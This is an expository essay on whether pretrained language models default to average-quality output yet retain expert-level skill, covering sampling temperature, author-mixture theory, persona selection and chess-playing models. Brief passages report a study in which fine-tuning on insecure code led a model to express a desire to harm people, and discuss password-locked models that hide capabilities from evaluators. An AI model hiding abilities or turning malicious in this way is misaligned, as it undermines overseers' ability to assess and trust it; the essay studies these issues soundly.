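# Eliciting expert-level performance from pretrained language models through prompting and fine-tuning

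## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a vast collection of writing by people of every skill level. For example, the web has thousands of answers to the question of how to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers. Some are students' first attempts, which crash when the list is empty. Many tutorials present bubble sort, which works but becomes very slow on long lists, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A professional would normally call Python's built-in sorting function, which takes one line. The range is even wider for short stories, which include school homework, fan fiction, and stories that a magazine editor chose from a thousand submissions.

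The model has learned from all of them. Whether it writes like the student or the professional when somebody simply asks is a separate question from whether it could write like the professional given a better request or further training. Evidence on one question can be useless for the other.

### How a model learns to write

Pretraining uses nearly all of the computing power that goes into training a model. Developers split the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. As Andrej Karpathy (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, explained in a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in his example) at each position in a document. Training treats the token that actually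 came next as the correct answer and raises its probability, whether the document contains a right proof or a wrong one.

To produce text, the program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At temperature $T$, the program draws a token that has learned probability $p$ with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At $T = 1$, the draw follows the learned probabilities. At $T = 0.5$, if the only two tokens have learned probabilities of 60% and 40%, the program draws them about 69% and 31% of the time. As $T$ approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%. Researchers call always choosing that token greedy sampling.

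A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues documents and has not been trained to follow instructions. In Karpathy's example, a base model asked to write a poem about bread and cheese may respond with more requests of the same kind, because lists of requests are a common kind of document. A prompt that begins "Here is a poem about bread and cheese" works better.

A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant. In the recipe Karpathy described, contractors write tens of thousands of ideal responses for the model to imitate. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a final round of training makes the kind of answer they ranked highly more likely. ChatGPT and nearly all the other systems the public uses are post-trained models. Their answers therefore reflect what contractors and raters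 liked as well as what the web contains.

A prompt is the text that a user supplies. OpenAI's *How to work with large language models*, a guide for programmers, lists several kinds: a plain instruction, the beginning of a text to complete, a role to play, or demonstrations, which are examples of the task already done. An expert-role prompt gives the model the role of an expert, as in "You are a physicist". Demonstrations can also be used in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Karpathy noted that fine-tuning can use the same training procedure as pretraining, with only the dataset changed.

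### The default claim and the retention claim

The default claim is that a base model writes at the typical level of its training text when it has no signals of quality. The retention claim is that the same model has still learned expert-level patterns that it does not show by default.

Karpathy said that the training data for a physics question can include a student's wrong solution alongside an expert's right one. He claimed first that models distinguish poor solutions from good ones, and second that they imitate the whole range unless the user asks for a good one.

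Either claim could be true without the other. A small model might learn what ordinary code looks like but fail to learn expert code, because expert code was too rare in its training text or too intricate. It would then write middling code whatever the prompt, so the default claim would be true and the retention claim false. Another model might fail to keep the plot consistent over a long story, and so write worse than the typical amateur by default, yet produce something close to professional work with a better prompt. The retention claim would then be true and the default claim false, because the default output would be below the typical level.

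"Typical" here means typical of the training text, which is not a representative sample of people. Programmers who publish their solutions are a selected group. Developers then filter the text they collect and mix web pages with books, Wikipedia and code repositories in proportions they choose. A model could therefore write at the typical level of its training text and still do better than most people who might attempt the same task. The usual argument for the default claim is that the training text is the work of a mixture of authors, whom the model imitates in proportion. If so, what counts as typical also depends on the prompt, since different prompts lead the model to imitate different authors.

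The retention claim also has a stronger form. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes recent work as showing that base models already have strong abilities and that post-training adds little to them. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about as strong. It holds that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training selects a format and a style. The retention claim requires only that, for some tasks, some expert-level patterns survive pretraining. Post-training may still teach a great deal.

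### Three meanings of "average"

People who call a model's output average can mean different things. One meaning is that each output is a random draw from the range of quality in the training text. If so, a hundred requests for a sorting function would return crashing code, bubble sorts and one-line professional answers in roughly the proportions found in that text. The results would be average only when taken together, since any one of them could be excellent or useless.

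Another is a blend of all the sources. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described such a blend in his 2024 New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He argued that a story of ten thousand words embodies a great many choices, and a short prompt settles only a few of them. A program can fill in the rest by averaging the choices that other writers have made. He considered that average the least interesting set of choices possible and blamed it for the blandness of machine-written prose.

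Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has experimented with language models for years, objected that text usually has no such average. In a reply that a reader quoted in the forum thread *Why AI isn't going to make art*, he argued that no letter lies halfway between "a" and "b", so the program has to pick one and is then committed to it. This seems right for single tokens but is less conclusive for whole stories, since a plot could take its opening from one tradition and its ending from another. Gwern also disputed the cause of the blandness. In his experience, base models often write bizarre and funny text, and he attributed the blandness to post-training, which he said narrows a wide range of styles to a few. This is one experienced user's testimony rather than a measurement, but it is reason enough not to treat a dull chatbot as evidence about base models.

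The last meaning is the single most common answer, which is roughly what a low temperature produces. It can be much better or much worse than a random draw. Suppose 40% of the solutions to a problem in the training text are right, and the wrong ones are spread over twenty different mistakes at 3% each. The most common answer is then correct, even though most of the solutions are wrong. If the other 60% share one misconception instead, the most common answer is that misconception. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned, about tests of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model), that a model at temperature 0 can keep returning the same wrong answer even when drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. In fiction, the most common choice is the cliché, which few good writers would pick.

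Greedy sampling only roughly returns a model's most common answer, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose 60% of answers begin with token A and split evenly into ten versions, while 40% begin with token B and are identical. The B answer is the most common, at 40% against 6% for each A answer, but greedy sampling starts with A and so never produces it.

The default claim makes most sense as a claim about random samples at temperature 1, because pretraining fits the distribution of those samples to human text. Tests at temperature 0 or on a chat assistant measure something else.

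### What "expert-level" can mean

"Expert-level" has a definite meaning only relative to some measure. For the sorting function, the obvious measure is correctness, meaning how many test cases the code passes. The result also depends on the number of tries, so researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that is right in 40% of independent draws on a problem has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in five, though somebody still has to identify it. Correctness also misses part of what experts do, since bubble sort passes the tests even though it is slow.

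In competitive games, a rating measures performance. A chess rating summarises a player's results against rated opponents, so it places a program on the same scale as human players, from club level to grandmaster.

Stories have neither tests nor ratings, so the best available measure is the blind preference of skilled judges, who compare texts without knowing which came from a person. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a paper on training models to write better, notes that the paired comparisons developers use in training usually do not let the judge reject both texts, even if they are equally poor. Because a win shows only that the judge preferred one text to the other, a claim about expert-level writing requires a comparison with an expert's work.

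### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation gets a model to show an ability it already has, while teaching gives it a new one. Telling them apart requires a definition of having an ability, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer an informal one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability itself. In their example of translating single French words into English, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

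The definition leaves out any skill that no known prompt elicits but that appears after a little fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this gap, whereas *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts both prompting and fine-tuning as means of elicitation. The wider usage is more natural for the retention claim, which concerns what the model has learned, not how easily a user can reach it. But it creates a difficulty, because fine-tuning can teach the model new skills as well as elicit existing ones.

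A base model might solve 10% of a set of programming problems, and 80% after fine-tuning on a thousand expert solutions. It may have had the skill all along and needed to be shown which kind of answer to give. It may have learned the skill from the expert solutions. Or it may have learned only to format its answers as the scoring program requires. The two scores are consistent with all three explanations. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) write in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that elicitation and teaching can both raise accuracy.

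Their proposal is to measure how much information the model had to take from the examples. Let $x_i$ be an input, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\theta_{i-1}$ the parameters after training on the first $i-1$ examples. The loss $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. In bits, that comes to 0 for a certainty and 1 for a coin flip. The excess description length is

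$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the final parameters and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average loss on new examples. The sum adds up the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. The subtracted term is what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model.

This measure separates cases that accuracy does not, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the loss starts at 5 bits per answer and ends at 1, over a hundred examples. If one example is enough to bring the loss down to 1, the sum is 5 + 99 = 104 bits and the excess is 4. If the loss falls steadily across all hundred, the sum is about 300 bits and the excess about 200. Both models start and finish at the same loss, but the second takes about fifty times as much information from the data.

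A single example can improve performance a lot when the model's only uncertainty is which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could fairly be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which is wanted. They therefore expect elicitation to need little information relative to the improvement, with each further example adding less. They expect teaching to need much more, and the information added per example may rise for a while before it falls. This measure depends on the training procedure and can be distorted early on while the model learns the answer format, and the theory so far covers only fine-tuning on examples with known answers. A simpler check to use alongside it is to test the model on a task the examples don't cover. If fine-tuning on twenty sorting functions also improves the model's code for reading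 dates, the sorting functions are very unlikely to have taught it how to write that code.

Poor output may understate what a model can do, which matters to anyone who has to judge one. One good result under a reasonable prompt can be strong evidence of an ability, while a bad result shows only that the prompt did not work, as the early blog post *GPT-3* remarked of that model. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude from their definition that the absence of an ability is hard to establish, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after release. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous skill could be a serious mistake, and *Bits That Count*, a later paper on excess description length, stresses that a model with such a skill and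 no suitable prompt poses a very different risk from a model without the skill. But this argument can also be abused, because anyone can answer a failure by saying that the right prompt is still out there, and no number of failures will refute them. So the burden is on whoever asserts the retention claim to produce either the prompt or a fine-tuned model with some reason to think that the fine-tuning did not teach the skill.

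## What next-word prediction implies about the quality of output

If a base model matched its training text perfectly and we knew who wrote that text, we could calculate how often the model would produce good work. Real models match the text only approximately, but the calculation shows why the default claim is plausible, how a prompt can improve the output, and which part of the retention claim needs separate evidence.

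### A mixture of authors

Suppose that authors come in types, such as experts and novices. The probability that a particular text follows a particular context is then

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{type}} p(\text{type} \mid \text{context}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{type}, \text{context})$$

The first factor is the probability that an author of that type wrote the context, and the second is the probability that such an author would continue it with that text. The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds however one divides authors into types. It describes a language model only if training has brought the model's probabilities close to those of human text.

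*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula with an integral over a speaker's possible states and tests how closely models match it in conversation. A model that has learned the distribution of human replies should give those replies about as much probability as it gives its own samples. The seven base models tested came close to this, but their post-trained versions gave their own replies much more probability than human ones. The mixture formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for base models and a poor one for chat assistants. But the test averages over all speakers, so a model could pass it and still imitate a rare type of speaker badly.

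Consider a question with one right answer. Experts make up 10% of the authors who answer such questions, competent writers 60% and novices 30%. They are right 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. A random sample at temperature 1 is then right with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.45$$

The prompt can also include a cue, such as a technical phrase that 50% of experts would use before answering, but only 5% of competent writers and 1% of novices would. Under Bayes' rule, each type's new share is its old share multiplied by the probability that the type would produce the cue, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

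| Author type | Share of authors | Right answers | Probability of the cue | Share after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 90% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Competent | 60% | 50% | 0.05 | 36% |
| Novice | 30% | 20% | 0.01 | 4% |

A random sample is now right about 73% of the time.

A cue helps only if experts use it much more than other people do. If 40% of competent writers and novices also used the phrase, accuracy would rise from 45% to just 46%. Some expert-role prompts contain only a claim to expertise, which could be a weak cue because anybody can write one. Even a phrase that only experts used would raise accuracy no higher than 90%.

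The model's own output also becomes part of the context. If the model answers several such questions in one document, its second answer is right 54% of the time when the first was right and 38% of the time when the first was wrong. This is because a right answer makes it more likely that the document's author is an expert. A document that starts badly therefore tends to continue badly, and each document stays roughly at one author's level instead of blending the levels of all the authors.

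### Whether models infer who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and ten statements. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and used them, without author labels, to train a small recurrent network (an older design than today's language models).

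Of the articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. If the network had blended its sources, nearly every article would have mixed the two sets of statements and been consistent only with an O-type author.

Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. The probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token of an unfamiliar article. When he then started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had inferred the author's type, and that inference affected what it generated.

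Something similar can happen with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network nonetheless predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

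Neither experiment requires much skill, however. A-type statements are no harder to write than B-type ones, and complaints are about as easy as praise. Once the network has identified the author, continuing the text is easy in both experiments, but an expert's next line can be far harder to produce than a novice's.

### How a model can beat its sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They call each contributor an expert, however weak. In their idealised setting, $k$ experts face the same range of questions, and one expert, chosen uniformly at random, answers each question. The model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it, and every test question could have come up in training. A reward function scores the answers.

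Training then makes the model's distribution equal to $\bar{f}$, the average of the experts' distributions $f_1, \ldots, f_k$. The expected reward $R$ of an average of distributions is the average of their expected rewards, so

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This gives Proposition 1, that perfect imitation of equally weighted experts never beats the best of them. In the example above, one expert, six competent writers and three novices average 45% accuracy, and the best of them has 90%.

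By Proposition 2, the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most probable answer. That answer has the most support across the experts, so a low temperature works as a vote. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, but the winner needs only a plurality.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe two situations in which the vote succeeds. Proposition 3 concerns a single expert who picks an answer at random with some fixed probability and otherwise answers correctly. If one of ten possible answers is right and the expert picks at random half the time, the right answer has a probability of 55% and each wrong answer has a probability of 5%. Sampling at a low temperature then removes nearly all the errors.

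Proposition 4 concerns specialists who are always right within their own field and guess at random outside it. Their fields cover every question without overlapping. With four specialists and ten possible answers, the model gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 7.5%. It can therefore outperform every specialist if the test includes questions from at least two fields. This works without identifying the right specialist for each question, because the other specialists' guesses are spread over all ten answers.

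In both situations the errors are random, but real authors can share a misconception. A random sample answers the earlier question correctly 45% of the time. If the wrong answers are split among eleven mistakes at 5% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises accuracy to 88%, and a temperature near zero raises it to almost 100%, above the experts' 90%. But if 50 of the 55 percentage points of wrong answers fall on one misconception, a temperature near zero makes the model wrong almost every time.

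A good cue can reverse this. If the misconception accounts for the same proportion of each type's mistakes, the technical phrase in the earlier example cuts the misconception's share to about 25%, against 73% for the right answer. A low temperature now helps, because the cue has changed how much weight each type gets and made the right answer the most likely one.

TruthfulQA, a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, comes close to the case of the shared misconception, because it uses questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas recounts that every model tested gave mostly false answers under an ordinary prompt, and that large models were wrong more often than small ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and included truthful answers to unrelated questions, raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to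 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Since the helpful prompt contained none of the answers to the test questions, some of the improvement probably came from knowledge the model did not show by default, though some could have come from more cautious answers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the vote works in practice. Their chess models, which learned only from players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300, played at around 1500 when the temperature was near zero. Pretrained language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters also answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures, but this does not show that they outperformed the people who wrote their training text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of errors and say they offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

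### Specialists and combined knowledge

Proposition 1 assumes that experts are weighted equally, which is unrealistic because a lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to answer a legal question. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, and that a test draws equally on both fields. Either alone would score 50%. If each wrote 90% of the answers in their own field, a random sample from a model of the two would be right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the time, without lowering the temperature. This calculation uses the same mixture formula as before, with the question as the cue.

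Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They prove that a model can beat two experts $a$ and $b$ in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f)$ is the expected reward of $f$ on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the answer. In words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions where they are the better of the two. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ is better at everything and writes 90% of the text, it holds, yet the model still does worse than $a$.

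The other two modes in the taxonomy are skill denoising, which is the vote described above, and skill generalization, in which the model combines knowledge from several sources to answer questions that no single source could.

To test all three, Abreu and colleagues took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the facts. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs from their own incomplete or partly wrong versions of the network. For the tests of denoising and selection, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs.

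In the denoising test, each expert had 20% of the facts right and random errors in the rest. After training on 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. The number of experts matters because five would typically give one right answer and four different wrong ones, so no answer would stand out. Among a hundred, about twenty agree on the right answer and the wrong answers vary. The test confirms that voting works when errors are random, as they were here by design.

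The selection test divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how often the experts wrote about the areas they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model was almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

Generalization was much harder. Each question required linking two facts from different experts' areas, as in asking for the birthplace of a book's author. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the single facts and on 80,000 linked pairs in which one expert knew both facts. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new linked questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple statistics about which names occur together. More varied phrasing in the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%.

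Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into one of selection, since some expert knew each step. The result is a reason for caution about the retention claim, because a model can have all the necessary knowledge and still fail to combine it. It is also encouraging, because writing out the intermediate fact recovered much of the missing performance.

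### The persona selection model

The mixture formula fits base models best, but most people use post-trained ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation of how the two are related. They write for Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, such as real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

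A strict version of this account treats fine-tuning as another kind of cue. Each training example gives more weight to the types of author who would have written it and less to others. This would explain why Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also led it to express a desire to harm people. Malicious authors are more likely than honest ones to slip in insecure code, so the training would have given malice more weight. The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. An honest author would also comply with such a request, so the code was no longer evidence of malice.

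In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues link the default Assistant persona to a single direction in a model's internal activations. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant at least partly from something the base model had already learned.

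Marks and colleagues describe a view, common among some developers, that base models can write high-quality code but often do not, because such code is not always the most probable continuation, and that post-training brings out this ability. They say that how far this is true is very poorly understood, and they cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training adds little. However, Donoway and colleagues found in 2025 that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

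Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the underlying model could have its own goals and only play the part; at the other, it could be a neutral simulator in which all goals belong to the characters. But they reject the view that a post-trained model is still purely a text predictor. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability exercise and a harmful task. Its continuation gave the outcome that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other outcome 1%. Across variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. So fine-tuning does more than act as a cue, and Marks and colleagues expect the argument that post-training teaches little to weaken as developers do more post-training.

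### When persona directions form

If post-training selects a persona, the base model must already represent it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies from many points in its pretraining. For each of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor), they had the model write passages that showed the trait and passages that showed its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for the trait. They could then steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it wrote.

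Usable directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early copies of the base model still steered the fully post-trained one. But the directions kept changing after they became usable. The earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its post-trained version. A separate paper, *Whether, Not Which* (2026), similarly reports that probes read emotion equally well from base and post-trained models.

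These are good reasons to think that pretraining creates representations of personas, but none of the four traits is a skill. Humour comes closest, and in OLMo-3 it had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the delay to the model still acquiring the sense of context that humour requires. Even for humour, the judge scored whether the text was playful rather than whether it was funny. A direction for sounding like a mathematician could similarly form long before the model could do mathematics.

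### From an author's type to an author's ability

The retention claim requires the model both to recognise when an expert is writing and to do what experts do. *R$^2$A* (2026) separates these by dividing the mixture formula into persona selection, which determines which persona applies, and persona realization, which produces that persona's behaviour.

In the running example, a failure of realization could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that a model judges the author's type perfectly, but is right only 60% of the time instead of 90% when it imitates an expert. Its default accuracy falls only from 45% to 42%, because experts are just 10% of the authors. Training therefore puts only limited pressure on the model to close the gap, and the gap is hard to notice in ordinary output. The technical phrase would raise accuracy to 55% instead of 73%. An experimenter who saw the rise from 42% to 55% might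 reasonably hope that a stronger cue would raise it further, but no cue to the author's type could raise the accuracy of random samples from this model above 60%.

There is a good argument that pretraining teaches some of the skill. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned to multiply multi-digit numbers. Expert writing contains many places where predicting the next token requires competence, but many more where familiarity with the style is enough. For example, a proof may run to hundreds of tokens and depend on a single step of insight. A model that has learned how mathematicians write will predict most of the proof well and can still get that step wrong.

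Some of those steps may be too hard for a model because of how it generates text. Andreas notes that standard planning methods search through many branches for as long as necessary, whereas a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A mathematician may have spent a month on a line that the model has to produce at once. Writing out intermediate work eases this limit, as it did with the linked facts. But published expert writing usually leaves out the false starts, so training data may include thousands of finished proofs and few records of how anyone found them.

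A high score does not prove that the model has learned the expert's skill either. If the wrong answers are again scattered, the model that is right only 60% of the time when it imitates an expert gives the right answer a probability of 42% and each of the eleven wrong answers about 5%. At a temperature near zero, it is right almost every time, more often than any of its authors, including the experts it cannot properly imitate.

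## Chess experiments, where skill can be measured

Chess ratings measure the skill of human players, and researchers can rate a model trained on their games on roughly the same scale. In most kinds of writing, nobody knows how skilled each author in the training text was, and the quality of the model's output is a matter of judgement. With chess, researchers can select training games by the players' strength, then measure how far the model's default play falls short of what it has learned and how much of that gap closes when the model is given a cue to the player's level.

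### Ratings and notation

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated $d$ points above the opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a 400-point advantage raises that to 91%. Players gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to nearly 3000 for the best professionals, and 2500 is the usual threshold for a grandmaster.

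Most of the experiments use games from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its games and rates players with Glicko-2, a system related to Elo. Most Lichess players have ratings between 1000 and 2000, according to *ChessGPT* (2023), a paper on training language models with chess data. Ratings from different sites and organisations do not match exactly, so a difference of 50 or 100 points between two experiments means little.

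Players usually record games in a plain-text format called Portable Game Notation. "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means White moved a pawn to the square e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White moved a knight to f3. Headers in square brackets above the moves can give the event, the players' names and ratings, and the result. A language model can learn from these files as it does from any other text.

This notation leaves almost no room for style. Brilliant and terrible moves are written the same way, so a model cannot raise its rating by sounding like a master. But beginners and masters choose different openings and make different mistakes, so a model can still infer a player's level from the game so far, just as it might infer an author's level from a paragraph.

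### Playing better than every source

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test their theory that a low temperature works as a vote among a model's sources. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. The models, ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, are named for the highest player rating allowed in their training games. The training text contained the moves and result of each game, but no ratings or rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

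At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Even a 1450 player has an expected score of 93% against a 1000 player under the Elo formula. The models beat the best players in their training data only at low temperatures.

To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. At each turn they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It improved the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This uneven gain makes sense, because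 a weak player can make reasonable moves for most of a game and then give away the queen. A vote that removes a few such blunders can raise a player's rating by hundreds of points.

ChessFormer 1500 did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those games were not diverse enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If stronger players tend to share their remaining mistakes, a vote among them will not remove those mistakes.

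As a measure of diversity, they took the entropy of the moves that people played in a given position and divided it by its largest possible value:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m)}{\log_2 N}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the share of players who chose move $m$, and $N$ is the number of legal moves. $H$ is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. On average, $H$ was highest in the games with a limit of 1000, lower with 1300, and lowest with 1500.

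The trend fits the explanation but is far from proving it. Zhang and colleagues could measure entropy only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which come mostly from the opening, whereas many decisive mistakes happen in middle-game positions that occur only once. Low entropy also does not mean that the popular move is good. A network of this size, trained in this way, may be unable to play much above 1500. That would also explain why ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 played at about the same level, although the rating limits on their training data differed by 300 points.

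ChessFormer shows that random sampling can understate what a model has learned from weak players. It cannot show whether a model that imitates a wide range of players also retains the patterns of the best ones, because its training data included no games by strong players.

### A direction for skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used games from a more mixed set of players. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1690. Like ChessFormer, the models were not given ratings, and the larger one had 50 million parameters.

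The larger model scored 64% against a level of Stockfish that Karvonen rates at about 1300, so the model's rating was around 1400. It therefore seems to have played worse than the typical player in its training data, although the two ratings come from different scales. This somewhat supports the suspicion that ChessFormer was limited by its network rather than by the diversity of its training games.

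Karvonen then looked for signs that the models had inferred the players' strength. He first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but the error on an untrained network was only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings. He therefore switched to a clearer task, separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The models had been trained only to predict the next character, and knowing a player's strength helps with that.

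Karvonen tested whether this estimate affects the moves by steering the models with a skill direction, the difference between their average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 games by weak players. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations in several layers should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should make it play as if they were weaker.

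Each version played 5,000 games from the normal starting position and another 5,000 from boards set up with 20 random moves, always against the same weak level of Stockfish. The table gives their scores, with draws counting as half a win.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
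| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games that began after 20 random moves, the 16-layer model scored 2.6 times as much with the skill direction as without it. That converts to a gain of about 230 Elo points, compared with 23 from the normal starting position. The conversion is rough because the random moves often leave one side with a large advantage.

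Karvonen argues that random moves look like the play of very weak players, so the model predicts more weak play. When he ran the probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classed 99.4% as low skill. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because the probe could only class games as "low" or "high" and these games resemble neither group of human players, but combined with the gain from steering it is good evidence for his explanation. Steering had less lost skill to recover from the normal starting position, because nothing there suggested weak players and the average player in the training data was already stronger than the model.

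The increases are more informative than the decreases because it is much harder to improve play by accident than to worsen it. Almost any large disturbance to a network could make it play worse, even though Karvonen checked that over 98% of the moves remained legal. Karvonen tried several layers and strengths and reported the best results. This selection may explain part of the small gain from the normal position, but hardly the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%.

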